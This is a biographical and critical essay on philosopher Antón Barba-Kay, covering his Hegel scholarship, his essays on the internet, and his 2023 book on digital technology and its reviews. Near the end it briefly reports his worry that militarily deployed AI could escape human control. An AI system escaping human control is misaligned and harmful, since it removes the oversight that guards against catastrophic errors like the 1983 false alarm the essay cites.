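# Antón Barba-Kay: academic career and writing on digital technology and AI

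## Education and academic posts up to Deep Springs

Antón Barba-Kay is a philosopher who began as a scholar of nineteenth-century German thought and later turned to the internet and artificial intelligence. He earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2013 and taught philosophy at the Catholic University of America in Washington, D.C., until 2022. He then held a chair in the humanities at Deep Springs, a tiny college on a cattle ranch in California. Cambridge University Press published his book *A Web of Our Own Making* in 2023. He has since left Deep Springs for research fellowships on technology.

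Barba-Kay earned two bachelor's degrees before Chicago, one from St. John's College and one from the University of Cambridge, according to Georgetown Law's profile *Antón Barba-Kay*. St. John's is an American liberal arts college with campuses in Annapolis and Santa Fe, and it has no departments or majors. Every student follows the same four-year course of original works, from Homer and Plato to the twentieth century. The course includes mathematics and science, and students learn geometry by working through Euclid's proofs at the blackboard. Classes are mostly discussions around a table. Students in an ordinary philosophy department, by contrast, specialize in philosophy, take courses by field (logic, ethics, the theory of knowledge) and read a good deal of recent journal work.

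Barba-Kay wrote his doctorate at the Committee on Social Thought, an interdisciplinary doctoral programme at the University of Chicago. The university's alumni page *Anton Barba-Kay* lists coursework, languages, teaching, a dissertation and the Fundamentals exam among the parts of the degree. For the exam, each student draws up a short list of major books from several fields and answers questions on them. The dissertation can be on almost any subject. The university's *Recent Dissertations* includes one from Barba-Kay's year on the folktales behind *King Lear* and another on whether a liberal state could have room for Plato's philosopher-kings.

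Barba-Kay moved from Chicago to Catholic University the year he received his doctorate and stayed for nine years. Biographies differ on his rank there. The Institute for Human Ecology, a research centre at the university, lists him as "Professor of Philosophy" from 2013 to 2022, while Georgetown Law and Argumenta's author page *Antón Barba-Kay* list him as "Associate Professor", the rank below full professor. Most likely, the institute used "professor" loosely, as Americans often do for anyone who teaches at a university.

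### Scholarship on Hegel

The dissertation was titled *Intelligence Incarnate: The Logic of Recognition in Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit*. G.W.F. Hegel published the *Phenomenology*, his first major book, in 1807. He uses "recognition" for the idea that a person can be free only among others who treat them as free and whom they treat as free in return. In the book's best-known passage, two people fight for each other's recognition. One gives in and becomes the other's servant, and the winner finds that respect from someone he has subjugated is worth very little.

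Barba-Kay returned to the subject in *Why Recognition Is a Struggle*, a 2016 article in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy* about Hegel's writings from the first years of the nineteenth century, when he gave up love as the centre of his thinking. *The Aesthetics of Agency in Kant and Schiller*, published the same year, is about why art became so important to German philosophers. Barba-Kay argues that aesthetics, the philosophy of art and beauty, gained its new standing as a response to a difficulty in Immanuel Kant's moral theory, that of explaining how a person can identify with an outward action. In his account, the poet Friedrich Schiller then gave aesthetics a larger role.

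In the later articles, Barba-Kay brings the two interests together by considering what kind of writing the *Phenomenology* is. *What Is Novel in Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit* (2019) argues that Hegel deliberately gave the book features of a novel. It tells one continuous story and, much as a dramatist would, contrasts what is really happening with what the central character believes is happening. It also has a turning point of confession and forgiveness, a theme the critic Friedrich Schlegel had singled out as essential to novels. Barba-Kay does not say that the *Phenomenology* is a novel, only that these features carry part of its philosophical content.

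*Hegel's Dialectical Art* makes a larger claim of the same sort. It is Barba-Kay's contribution to a journal issue by Seddone, Werner and colleagues, *Naturalism and Normativity in Hegel's Philosophy* (2019). Naturalism, in this debate, is the attempt to explain how human beings can be physical creatures, subject to causes like any animal, and also free agents who answer to reasons. Kant deliberately kept the two apart so that no discovery about the physical world could threaten moral freedom. Most philosophers after him wanted to reunite them, and Barba-Kay observes that they have long agreed on roughly what a good account would look like, which raises the question of why they still ask for one.

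His answer starts from a point on which John McDowell and Robert Pippin, two leading readers of Hegel, agree despite their long dispute over the details: people learn to act for reasons by growing up among others who hold them to reasons. If that is right, even a correct argument cannot by itself settle the matter for a society whose everyday habits treat freedom and nature as separate. Barba-Kay suspects that modern society is like this, and mentions the authority that institutions give to quantitative reasoning, the thin recognition available in mass societies, and technological, political and economic alienation.

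Barba-Kay finds the same trouble in Hegel's own thought. Hegel held that his philosophy could only have come once modern institutions had begun to make freedom real. Yet in his 1820s lectures on fine art, he called modern people amphibious, because they have to live in two contradictory worlds and find no satisfaction in either. So his philosophy seems to depend on modern life being in better shape than he thought it was.

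On this reading, the way out is through art. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant had described a kind of meaning that only works of art have. A statement of what a painting means can't replace the painting, because the meaning is in the paint and its arrangement. The parts seem to fit together for a purpose, although the painting serves none. To Schiller and the philosopher Friedrich Schelling, this looked like the union that Kant had ruled out, a material thing that appears free. Barba-Kay argues that Hegel built the *Phenomenology* on that pattern, even though by 1807 he ranked art below philosophy.

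The book traces a sequence of ideas that fail. It opens with the view that knowledge is simply a matter of pointing to what is there, as when someone says "now is night". Anyone who holds this view soon finds that they can't explain what the pointing picks out, since by noon "now" is day. Trying to live by the idea reveals its flaws, and a richer idea replaces it and then fails too. Each stage contains the meaning of the whole story and grows out of the one before. Hegel compares this to a bud that turns into a blossom and then a fruit, and Barba-Kay follows the historian of philosophy Eckart Förster in tracing the thought to Goethe's study of plants.

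None of this would make the book a work of art, since Aristotle also explained things by their growth towards an end, and nobody takes his treatises for artworks. Barba-Kay therefore stresses how the *Phenomenology* ends. Aristotle never claimed to deduce animals from plants or to stand at the point where history reaches its goal, but Hegel did claim something like the second. By absolute knowing he means the standpoint from which all the earlier failures turn out to have been necessary steps in one complete development, rather than knowledge of every fact. Much recent scholarship plays this down and presents Hegel's conclusions as provisional. Barba-Kay agrees that the claim to finality is hard to believe, but thinks that readers who drop it miss what Hegel was trying to do.

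According to Barba-Kay, Hegel was trying to change his readers. Kant had noticed that anyone who calls a thing beautiful claims everyone's agreement, and he called the shared sense behind such judgments the *sensus communis*. This could be a taste that people already share or one they have yet to acquire. Schiller took it in the second sense, hoping that beauty would help to form a community that did not yet exist. On Barba-Kay's account, Hegel gave that role to philosophy. Readers who work through the *Phenomenology* come to see their divided lives as parts of a whole, and by acknowledging this together they gain a unity that their institutions do not supply. Hegel is not a revolutionary, since the institutions stay as they were, but he also does not tell people to stop looking for a solution, which is roughly McDowell's advice.

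Plenty of text supports the likeness between the *Phenomenology* and a work of art, including Hegel's own description of the stages as a gallery of images. It is harder to show that he meant the book to affect readers as art affects an audience. He did write in the preface of bringing spiritual life to ready-made abstract thoughts, and he told his friend Niethammer that German philosophy had to complete in thought what the French Revolution had done in practice. The rest of the argument is analogy with Kant and Schiller, which Barba-Kay offers as an outline of what would take a much longer study.

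In 1839 Ludwig Feuerbach, one of the radical critics who came after Hegel, called him the most accomplished of philosophical artists. These critics saw that perfection as part of the problem, because a system that already contains every possible position has no room for its readers. Barba-Kay reports this objection without discussing it further. He also admits that he has not settled whether a reconciliation that takes place only in thought is a kind of escapism. That worry seems more serious, since by his own account the practices that divide people continue as before.

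### Deep Springs

In 2022 Barba-Kay left Catholic University for the Robert B. Aird Chair of Humanities at Deep Springs. L. L. Nunn, an electric power magnate, founded the college in 1917 to prepare a select few for lives of leadership and service, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intimate Elite College Combines the Ethereal With the Down-to-Earth* (1994). The college admitted only men until 2018. A student writing in The Free Press describes a two-year program that admits twelve people from several hundred applicants and has never charged tuition. Almost any American university will accept the credits.

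A former visiting professor at Deep Springs, who later reviewed Barba-Kay's book for the magazine The Point, describes a college of fewer than thirty students who govern themselves, run both the college and the ranch, and choose their own professors and courses. In return for a free education, they owe only "service to humanity". According to the magazine Outside, the students also select the next year's class and do twenty hours of labour a week on top of two or three seminars, including branding cattle, irrigating crops and office paperwork.

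The valley has no cell service, and the nearest small town is fifty miles away. The reviewer lived there in May and June of 2021 and again in 2023, and both times the student body had banned the internet. But student rules do not apply to the faculty, and the college buildings have Wi-Fi. The reviewer admits to checking email there.

Barba-Kay probably did not get his views on technology from living at Deep Springs, since he published his first essay about the internet in 2019, before his appointment. The 2021 ban also came before he was appointed. His book refers to the college only once, without naming it, in a remark about neighbours rather than phones. He writes that it is wonderful to belong to so small a community and terrible to live "under the scrutiny of knowing eyes".

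He held the Aird chair only briefly and appears to have left it in the summer of 2024. The Institute for Human Ecology (2024) still gave him the title when it announced a lecture for 4 March 2024, as did a reviewer in The Point, writing about a week after Apple apologised for an iPad advertisement that May. UC San Diego's Institute for Practical Ethics, in *Current Researchers*, lists a fellowship for him from August 2024 and describes the chair as a former post. The summer departure is an inference, since the fellowship could have started while he still held the chair.

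## First essays on the internet, 2019 to 2022

Barba-Kay was still publishing on Hegel when he wrote his first essay about the internet, *The Sound of My Own Voice* (2019). It came out in The Point and in Eurozine, an online magazine linked to a network of European cultural journals.

Barba-Kay does not seem to have explained in public why he took up the subject. *Antón Barba-Kay's "A Web of Our Own Making"* (2023), a short piece he wrote about his book for the blog The Page 99 Test, describes the book's aims and the difficulty of writing about a technology that changes faster than print, but gives no reason for his choice of subject.

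The internet essay overlaps somewhat with his earlier work. The notes to Thoreau College's *Microcollege Education Against Digital Dehumanization*, a podcast interview, describe him as "rooted in classical and German philosophy". In the essay he attacks the prestige of data, much as he questions the authority of quantitative reasoning in one of his 2019 articles on Hegel. He also describes shame as something people feel when they see others looking at them, which is close to Hegel's idea that people depend on how others regard them. But he never mentions Hegel in the essay, so the connection is a guess.

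### The Sound of My Own Voice

The essay starts from the fact that the internet, unlike earlier media, lets anyone reply. Barba-Kay thinks this makes the internet politically important even when nobody is discussing politics, because a community depends on what its members can expect to say to one another.

Barba-Kay distinguishes information, the factual content of a remark, from context, which tells people how to respond to it. If a man says over dinner that he could murder his boss, his friends laugh because they know him and can hear his tone. A stranger who reads the same sentence on a screen lacks that context. People have always argued about how seriously to take a remark, but Barba-Kay thinks they used to share assumptions about what was normal or offensive, and that they now fight over those assumptions online, where a remark can reach anyone.

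Trolling depends on this loss. A troll provokes people while appearing sincere, and can always say afterwards that it was a joke. That works only if readers don't know enough about the speaker to tell a joke from a real opinion. Barba-Kay probably overstates how new the problem is, since readers of anonymous pamphlets had it too. Plenty of online groups are also small enough for members to know each other's humour, though he speaks only of a "relative absence" of shared context.

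When people can't rely on context, they look for statements that seem to need none. Numbers and scientific findings look neutral, so people now answer questions they once treated as moral with "studies have shown". Barba-Kay thinks this makes partisanship worse. Somebody has to decide what to measure and which results deserve attention, so no report is free of judgment. Readers with endless sources can easily find ones that confirm what they already think, and can take these to be simply the facts.

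His main example is climate policy. An opponent of a cap on carbon emissions could accept that human activity is warming the planet but have different priorities, arguing that the cap would eliminate too many jobs or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Supporters could reply that the damage from warming will be worse than the lost jobs, and the two sides might settle on a looser cap or on help for miners. According to Barba-Kay, the most prominent opponents instead deny, on supposedly scientific grounds, that humans are causing the warming.

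He attributes this to an assumption both sides share, that the science decides the policy. Anyone who accepts that assumption but doesn't want the cap has to attack the science. He partly blames the political left for often claiming scientific grounds for its positions on abortion, vaccines, sex education and the climate. The internet makes things worse by putting dubious science next to academic research, as if the two were equally plausible. The dispute is then very hard to settle, since people can compromise over the size of a cap but not over whether the warming is real.

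The example is weaker than it looks. Barba-Kay himself says that Americans have fought over scientific facts in their culture wars for thirty years, which means the habit began around 1989, before most people had heard of the internet. The internet may have spread the habit, but didn't start it. Opponents of climate policy do argue about priorities, too. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he talked mostly about jobs and costs, although he had also called global warming a hoax.

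The essay then discusses shame, which Barba-Kay defines as the experience of seeing others see us. He notes that it shows in the body, as when someone blushes. He calls the internet "essentially a shameless medium" because people at a screen can watch without being watched. Yet online life is full of public shaming. People post compromising details about someone in revenge, or write insulting reviews of a company for political reasons, and governments publish the faces of offenders they can't easily bring to justice. He argues that both the shamelessness and the shaming happen because a person's public appearance online is separate from their body, so accusers can stay out of sight while they expose someone to the whole world.

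The same separation helps explain online outrage. Many pleasant people become bullies when they drive, and Barba-Kay thinks something similar happens online, where people rarely have to face those they insult. The word "shameless" fits the accusers better than their targets, since someone who reads a thousand hostile replies knows that others are looking and may well feel ashamed.

Barba-Kay argues that people online value immediacy most. They can reach anyone directly, without the usual procedures and gatekeepers, which feels democratic. But the gatekeepers also gave people a common set of facts to argue from. He draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that modern people don't need to know how the world works, only to believe that they could find out if they wished. In practice nobody can check much for themselves, so people in a scientific society have to trust more authorities than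 people in earlier societies did. Online, anyone who dislikes what one authority says can find another.

Barba-Kay is dissatisfied with talk of a "post-truth" age, in which voters pick their facts to suit their party, and with the proposed cure of a politics based on facts. He argues that politics never rested mainly on facts, and that facts can't determine what a country should care about most. He thinks that both the left and the right still believe some facts are truer than others, but that they lack a source that everyone feels bound to listen to. He fears that without one, people will no longer distinguish law from arbitrary power.

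The essay ends with Trump, whom Barba-Kay calls "our first internet president". Earlier presidents had also suited the media of their day. Abraham Lincoln debated Stephen Douglas for three hours in front of an Illinois crowd, Franklin Roosevelt spoke on the radio for about thirty minutes at a time, and Ronald Reagan had been an actor. In Barba-Kay's account, Trump understood that holding attention online matters more than being right or consistent. John Kerry damaged his 2004 campaign by saying he had been for a measure before he was against it. In 2018 Trump said he saw no reason why it would be Russia that had meddled in the American election, changed "would" to "wouldn't" the next day, and went on making other headlines.

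Barba-Kay finds the essay's earlier themes in Trump's style. Supporters took his crudeness for sincerity, and he tweeted more than 2,500 times in his first year in office, mixing policy announcements with remarks about reality television. He presented the press and government agencies as obstacles between the people and their will. Barba-Kay worries most that once the public learns to treat a president's words as bids for attention, they mean nothing in a democratic debate, and attacks on rights and institutions seem to be only talk. He thinks the attacks do harm anyway, because norms and institutions protect people when their own side has lost.

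He grants that Trump first became famous on television and that political deadlock also helped him. He is less convincing when he does not attribute Barack Obama's success to a strategic use of online media. Obama's 2008 campaign raised hundreds of millions of dollars online and ran its own social network for volunteers. He also predicts that candidates will soon stop knocking on doors, but they have not stopped so far.

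Much of this is interpretation that data could not confirm or refute. Some of it is empirical, and the notes in Eurozine show that Barba-Kay relies on little data. For the claim that Americans reveal uglier attitudes in their online searches than in surveys, he cites two popular books, Seth Stephens-Davidowitz's *Everybody Lies* and Christian Rudder's *Dataclysm*. He adds that searching in private feeds people's nastiness as well as revealing it. He cites Matthew Hindman's *The Myth of Digital Democracy* for the figure that pornographic sites get about a hundred times the traffic of political ones. Hindman's book came out in 2009, and a count of visits to political sites misses the politics that people read on social media. Barba-Kay gives no source for the climate example, or for the statement that American polarization is at its highest since the late 1960s.

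The central claim, that the internet deepens partisanship, is also empirical, but Barba-Kay offers no data for it. One test would be whether people who spend a lot of time online have become more partisan than people who don't. His argument from the nature of the medium can explain how the internet might divide people, but it can't show how much it has done so.

### Two essays in Current

In these years Barba-Kay also published essays in The Hedgehog Review on vampire and zombie stories and on the myth of a bipartisan political centre. He returned to writing about the internet with *Tech Uncovers a Multitude of Sins*, which the online magazine Current published in February 2022. In it he wrote about attention in Christian terms.

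Barba-Kay accepts that corporate greed is partly to blame for people's ruined attention, since technology companies earn money from clicks, but he thinks this common complaint lets users off too easily. He describes staying up past bedtime to watch soccer clips, even though he is exhausted and knows he is wasting his time. He concludes that people enjoy not having to concentrate and don't really want a calmer, more thoughtful internet.

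He says that secular moral language has no place for such a desire, so he calls it sin, meaning a tendency to shrink the world to one's own convenience. He matches each cardinal sin with an online habit: wrath with outrage, gluttony with distraction, greed with gawking, sloth with procrastination, lust with peeping, envy with the fear of missing out, and pride with irony. He says the details of the list are unimportant. He is more concerned that each act is so small. A few minutes of scrolling hardly seems worth calling a sin, so people never ask whether it belongs in a good life.

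He also rejects the view that technology is neutral and only its use matters. He has heard pastors apply this view to pornography, saying that the sin is in the lust and not in the watching. He allows that someone could perhaps watch without lust, but he thinks most people are shaped by what they look at habitually, and that this applies to digital devices in general. His remedy is to practise undivided attention, and he regards its most complete form as prayer.

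The evidence here is mostly Barba-Kay's own experience, which many readers will recognise, but it doesn't show that the internet would stay much the same under a different business model. A casino also depends on a desire gamblers already have, and the design of its machines still affects how long they stay.

*One Cheer for Purdy*, published in Current in August 2022, has much less to do with technology. It is a review of *Two Cheers for Politics* by the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy, who holds that a government's legitimacy comes from the common will, expressed through voting. Purdy wants to give the vote to everyone living in the United States, including prisoners and unauthorized immigrants, and to make each state's power in the Senate reflect its population. Barba-Kay replies that such reforms could work only if Americans cared about their neighbours far more than they do. Since they trust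 each other so little, he suspects that a system designed to protect them from one another may be the best they can have.

Barba-Kay finds Purdy "oddly mum" on social media and digital technology but doesn't say what Purdy should have written about them. Another of his objections recalls the 2019 essay. Purdy wants to remove much of what stands between the people and power, and Barba-Kay sees an undeniable resemblance to Trump in this.

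### From the essay to the book

By the time of the Purdy review, Barba-Kay's book was forthcoming. Its third chapter, *The Sound of Our Own Voice* (2023), clearly grew out of the 2019 essay, and he changed only one word of the title. His summary of the chapter lists six parts, three of which have headings from the essay: "Context and information", "Facing and defacing" (the essay's section on shame) and "Little men, bigly" (its section on Trump).

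The chapter is more than seventy pages long and covers subjects that the essay left out or only touched on, including loneliness and democracy. In the passage that Barba-Kay quoted for The Page 99 Test, he says that a video call with one's grandchildren extends an existing relationship, but that being able to call also makes it easier to live far from them. He calls the internet "a social lubricant, and therefore a social solvent". In 2019 he had declined to say whether the internet favours democracy, as the Arab Spring seemed to promise, or despotism, as China's censorship suggested. In the chapter he argues that the internet is democratic in name only, and considers whether China's politics might be the form that suits it best.

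## The 2023 book and its reviewers

Cambridge University Press published *A Web of Our Own Making: The Nature of Digital Formation* in May 2023. Barba-Kay uses "digital formation" to mean the way digital tools shape their users' attention, desires and habits. He regards the digital revolution as "a basically dehumanizing force", though a reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, points out that he grants it has improved life in particular ways. The book's passages on AI predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, just after Barba-Kay had submitted the final manuscript.

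The book has an introduction and five chapters. The first chapter compares digital media with earlier upheavals in communication, and the second offers a short general theory of technology. The third is on politics and the fourth is on what people take to be real. Together they fill about 160 of the 256 pages. The fifth is a nine-page email from a fictional critic.

### A natural technology

Barba-Kay argues that digital technology is the first "natural technology", one so intuitive and useful that people stop noticing how it changes them. In a scholarly review that shares the book's title, *A Web of Our Own Making*, Matthew Stripling finds six meanings in the phrase. First, even toddlers can use the technology. Second, a single click can send an email or launch a missile, so the device feels like an extension of the user's will. Third, the smooth screen hides the cables, towers and satellites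 that make it work. Fourth, companies collect data on users and draw on it to anticipate and influence what they want. Fifth, the device mainly changes what people pay attention to, whereas most tools change something physical. Sixth, people come to treat the digital picture of the world as the standard of objective thought.

The Gospel Coalition's reviewer quotes Apple's claim, made when it introduced the iPad 3, that technology is at its best when it is invisible. Barba-Kay thinks this invisibility is the danger, because people rarely question a change they can't see.

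This puts him at odds with the view that tools are neutral and only their use matters, which he had already rejected in his 2022 essay on sin. The reviewer in Merion West (*A Web of Our Own Making*, 2024) also argues against this view, using the example of a hammer. A child given one will soon leave dents everywhere, because having a hammer makes people want to hammer things. The example shows that tools influence their users. But a hammer is about the simplest tool there is, so the example can't establish Barba-Kay's claim that digital technology differs in kind from other tools.

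In the book's introduction, *This Changes Everything (So What?)*, Barba-Kay argues that digital technology, unlike a steam engine or a wheel, has no particular job, and that it also connects people to one another. He thinks it is distinctive because it measures people while they use it to communicate. The publisher of a printed newspaper can't tell which paragraph a reader skipped, but the owners of a website can record what someone clicks, in what order and for how long, and change the next page accordingly. Users feel free because they do the clicking, but they are following routes that someone else planned to make them spend time and money.

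Broadcasters also measured their audiences and made programmes to suit the figures, but they worked from samples and showed everybody the same thing. Adjusting what each person sees from moment to moment is new, though it seems partly a matter of taste whether to call that a difference in kind or a very large difference in degree.

In the second chapter, *Led by Our Own Lights*, Barba-Kay denies that technology has a force of its own or that its progress is inevitable. He argues that each new tool changes what people regard as possible and necessary, and that even modern ideas of equality and human rights rest on industrialization. People invented cars, for example, to make travel easier, and then rearranged their towns so thoroughly that they can't imagine life without cars. Anyone who wants to walk to work still can, but Barba-Kay observes that the walker has to choose the harder way again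 every day, and that people find it unbearable to feel their effort is unnecessary. Daniel Witt quotes this passage in *Caught in a Web*, a review for the Christian magazine Salvo.

This is a good argument against the view that tools are neutral, because cars change life even for people who don't drive, but it doesn't single out digital technology. Barba-Kay adds that tools now change faster than the norms and practices around them can settle, which he thinks makes culture wars permanent. People had decades or centuries to get used to printing and firearms, but only a couple of decades to get used to the internet. In a passage quoted in The European Conservative's *The Digital Apocalypse Is Here*, he suggests that a twelve-year-old and a fifty-year-old today arguably differ more than ancient Egyptians who lived a thousand years apart. That is hard to believe of people who share a language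 and often a home. Speed is also a matter of degree, so the case that digital technology differs in kind still depends on its combination of measurement and communication.

### The mirror

Barba-Kay describes the device throughout as a mirror. A phone mostly shows its owner the world the owner wants to see, though it seems to show the world itself. The Point's reviewer applies this idea to an ordinary morning. Before smartphones, the reviewer might wake slowly and say something ridiculous to a spouse, or jump up and take the dog out. Now every day starts the same way, with texts from friends, a check on how the reviewer's tweets have done, and news of a contested election or a basketball playoff. None of it is unpleasant, but later, while talking to a child over breakfast or picking up a book to teach, the reviewer sometimes feels as if they are regaining consciousness.

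The obvious objection is that phones also supply plenty of facts unrelated to anyone's wishes. *Clicks of Desire* (2023), Tara Isabella Burton's review for The New Atlantis, mentions the life cycle of a fruit fly and the size of Idaho. According to Burton, Barba-Kay answers that with so much information available, what reaches people is what they went looking for, which tends to suit the story they already want to tell. This answer doesn't work for facts like the size of Idaho, which don't depend on who looks them up. It works better for disputed matters, where readers can choose among sources, the case he had described in his 2019 essay.

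Barba-Kay also thinks people obey data because they forget that they made it, and he calls this a form of idolatry. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer gives the example of American football, where coaches now use statistical models to help decide when to gamble on gaining the last two yards instead of kicking the ball away. Most coaches don't fully understand how these work, but if the gamble fails they can blame the models. The reviewer worries that people will use the same excuse in medicine or war.

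### Escaping politics

The third chapter extends this to politics. Barba-Kay argues that political life depends on limits, such as a shared place and shared meanings, and that the internet removes them. People online can choose their company by affinity. The Point's reviewer writes that even those who log on to argue about politics do it from nowhere and address nobody in particular. Barba-Kay concludes that the strongest political desire visible in people's use of the internet is "to escape from politics altogether". He thinks the internet weakens every kind of political order, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is good for democracy. In Western countries, he sees it pushing citizens towards either ethnic nationalism or a cosmopolitanism that ignores borders.

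Barba-Kay calls China the first fully developed "digitocracy", a regime that rules by technical control and surveillance. China is an awkward case here because such a government does not seem incoherent. One way to reconcile the two claims is to say that a state run by technical control has also escaped from politics, because its citizens no longer settle anything by argument.

American elections are a bigger difficulty for the claim that people want to escape politics. In 2020, well into the smartphone era, a larger share of eligible Americans voted than at any time in more than a century. Barba-Kay could answer that people may vote out of anger without wanting to deal with the other side. That is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since both voting and staying at home would count as evidence for it.

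Reviewing *A Web of Our Own Making* in *Theological Librarianship*, Kelsey Lambright (2024) calls the politics chapter an outlier that adds little to the book's argument and perhaps belonged in a separate book. The chapter's origin in the 2019 essay helps explain this impression. But the chapter is more connected to the rest of the book than Lambright suggests, because the wish to escape from politics is close to the wish for a world that suits oneself, which the mirror stands for.

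Lambright also finds the book's perspective, that of an American scholar of Western philosophy, noticeably limited, and wonders whether it applies to people without much access to digital technology. Roughly a third of the world's population was offline when the book came out. The thesis could still be true of everyone else, but Barba-Kay writes about "us" and "human beings" without distinguishing between the two groups.

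### Opting in to reality

Barba-Kay builds the fourth chapter, *Realities of Our Own Contrivance*, around three ideals that he thinks people pursue online: frictionlessness, obedience and perfection. Frictionlessness means getting things without effort. Playing an instrument can absorb a person completely, but only after a lot of practice, while scrolling gives a similar absorption immediately and takes no skill. Barba-Kay compares scrolling to junk food, which people keep craving because it doesn't nourish them.

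The ideal of obedience is about wanting another person's company but also wanting that person to do as one likes. Barba-Kay's examples include the popular ASMR videos on YouTube in which performers, playing a boyfriend or a doctor, murmur caring words to the camera. The viewer feels looked after by a person who asks for nothing back. Perfection, the vaguest of the three ideals, seems to include the wish to be entirely self-made, owing nothing to chance, history or birth.

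Barba-Kay writes that people could once opt out of reality now and then, by taking drugs for instance, but that they increasingly have to think about how to opt in. Opting in is hard even for people who try. The Point's reviewer goes running in the morning to get offline, then uploads the run to Strava, an app for recording and sharing exercise. Barba-Kay calls time offline that people value because it is good for them "a salutary attentional spinach", and he thinks digital life itself produces the desire for it.

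Burton admits that some of the book's observations are familiar, such as that counting steps spoils a country walk or that social media feeds use up attention. She is convinced by the number of examples and the philosophical links between them, which lead her to see a single change where others see separate annoyances. She thinks the way out is love, in the sense of attention to something outside oneself. On her reading, the virtual is to reality as pornography is to love, since pornography satisfies the self and love changes it. The number of examples is weaker support than she allows, because Barba-Kay chose them. A fair test would also need cases where people used the same devices without changing their habits.

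The religious language appealed particularly to Christian reviewers. The European Conservative's reviewer calls digital technology a new Tower of Babel and Barba-Kay "a major prophet". Barba-Kay himself makes the more careful claim that digital technology plays a role like that of religion in other ages, because people bring to it their longing to belong to something larger than themselves. He doesn't think that checking email stops anyone from worshipping God.

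He made the same comparison in a 2023 essay for The Hedgehog Review, "Enchantments of the One and Zero Mirror". According to *The Hedgehog's Array*, the magazine's newsletter, he argues there that digital technology has become the basis for how people understand their ultimate purposes. He likens it to Pentecost, when people of many languages all understood the apostles. One sentence in the newsletter's extract is almost identical to one in the book, so he probably adapted the essay from the book.

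### Whether "natural" is the right word

The Point's reviewer, who discloses having been Barba-Kay's colleague at Deep Springs, makes the most searching criticism of the thesis. People in the ancient world thought of skill as helping nature, as a doctor helps a body recover. Early modern thinkers began to wonder whether skill could overcome natural limits altogether. Barba-Kay presents digital technology as completing that project, the point at which human beings themselves become objects of design.

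The reviewer doubts that anyone can complete it, and quotes the Roman poet Horace's line that people can drive nature out with a pitchfork but it always returns. One example was the iPad advertisement of May 2024, in which a hydraulic press crushed musical instruments and cans of paint. Viewers were so horrified that Apple apologised. The reviewer also worries that calling the technology "natural" surrenders the idea of nature to technology companies, and would prefer to call it neither natural nor unnatural.

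Barba-Kay's definition partly addresses the worry about the word. In his own summary of the book, he defines a natural technology as one that is erasing the boundary between human nature and human design. He does not mean that it suits human nature. He answers the Horace argument in the second chapter, where he denies that technology is external to human nature or to who people "really" are. If tools have always been part of what people are, getting rid of phones would not restore a human nature untouched by technology.

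But this reply is hard to reconcile with other parts of the book. Anyone who calls a technology dehumanizing needs some idea of what a human being should be, and Barba-Kay has one. He writes that people's most vivid delights come from encounters they did not choose. Burton also takes him to believe that people can still tell the real thing from an imitation and want the real thing. That looks a lot like the resilient human nature the reviewer has in mind. Perhaps Barba-Kay thinks judgment and attention are achievements that people can lose. Human nature could then depend on tools and still be damaged by some of them. This is probably the best reading, though it makes "natural" an even odder word for him to use.

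The advertisement proves little, since people can hate an advert and still keep the device. The reviewer also concedes that a permanent human nature would do little to comfort people whose phones have become their way of life.

### Refusal and the executive's email

In the introduction, Barba-Kay tells readers who have started using digital technology to stop, those who haven't not to begin, and those who can't stop to keep trying to think about what they are doing. Later he writes that the only ethical way to use the technology is "to disobey it, to walk away". He doesn't expect many people to follow him, and says that any success will be partial and temporary. He adapts a saying from the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, that it is not for you to finish the work, nor to give it up.

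Witt summarizes the thesis as saying that digital technology is bad and nothing can be done about it. That goes too far, since Barba-Kay denies that technological progress is inevitable. Witt's reading is understandable, though, because in Barba-Kay's own account of walking to work, anyone who refuses a technology alone has to refuse it again every day, for reasons that come to seem arbitrary. Groups may find refusal easier. The Deep Springs students removed the daily choice by banning the internet for themselves, and such a rule seems more promising than willpower.

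The last chapter, *From My Inbox*, is a reply to the book from an imagined Silicon Valley executive, who insults Barba-Kay and offers him a job. The executive says that people want a deal on some nice stuff, some amusement, a bit of attention, and to be no worse off than most of their neighbours, not what Barba-Kay wants for them. In the executive's view, technology companies supply this, along with better health and safety and the hope of an end to suffering. The executive also thinks that critics like Barba-Kay are frauds who type their complaints on a new iMac, squeak with joy at a few retweets, and have no real wish to destroy what they attack.

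Barba-Kay prints no answer to the executive. Witt finds this pessimistic but thinks it supports the claim that digital technology is hard to criticise. The support is weak, because a bad book could also end with an objection its author couldn't answer. The European Conservative's reviewer compares the executive to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells Christ that people prefer comfort to freedom. In the novel, Christ says nothing and kisses him. If Barba-Kay had that scene in mind, his silence is a reply of sorts. It also fits his advice to change the subject rather than fight the technology directly.

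Even so, the chapter does not answer the charge that such criticism changes nothing. It somewhat weakens the accusation of hypocrisy, but that was never a strong argument, since a smoker can be right that cigarettes are harmful. Whether the book is useless depends on what its readers do, and The Point's reviewer, who plainly took it to heart, is still reaching for the phone at the end of the review.

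Barba-Kay's stated aim is modest enough that this does not undermine it. He wants to call things by their names so that people can see what is happening to them. Lambright thinks he has succeeded with any reader who finds some truth in the description. His own example of the walker suggests that seeing it will rarely be enough to make people stop.

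## Artificial intelligence and education, 2023 to 2026

In a passage from *A Web of Our Own Making* quoted in The Point's review, Barba-Kay says the most urgent danger from AI is "the possibility that AI will be deployed for military purposes" and escape human control. He considers this more urgent than "the death of theory", probably a reference to Chris Anderson's 2008 claim in Wired that anyone with enough data can rely on correlations without explanations.

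The military danger does not depend on very intelligent machines. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If the system had fired back automatically, nobody would have had the chance to question the warning.

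### Intelligence and judgement

Barba-Kay's long-term worry is what people will take intelligence to be. He writes that people who improve digital technology are building "a model of human intelligence, our perfect self", and that they become more like the model as they come to recognise themselves in it.

The reasoning seems to be roughly that engineers build machines that do some of the things minds do, such as predicting, ranking and answering questions, and that it is easy to measure how well the machines do them. On this account, people admire the results and start to use "intelligence" mainly for abilities of this kind. They then cultivate those abilities in themselves and neglect the ones nobody can score, such as working out whether a goal is worth having. Barba-Kay thinks modern science has put practical effectiveness ahead of philosophical meaning from the start, and he calls AI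 "the ultimate expression" of that choice.

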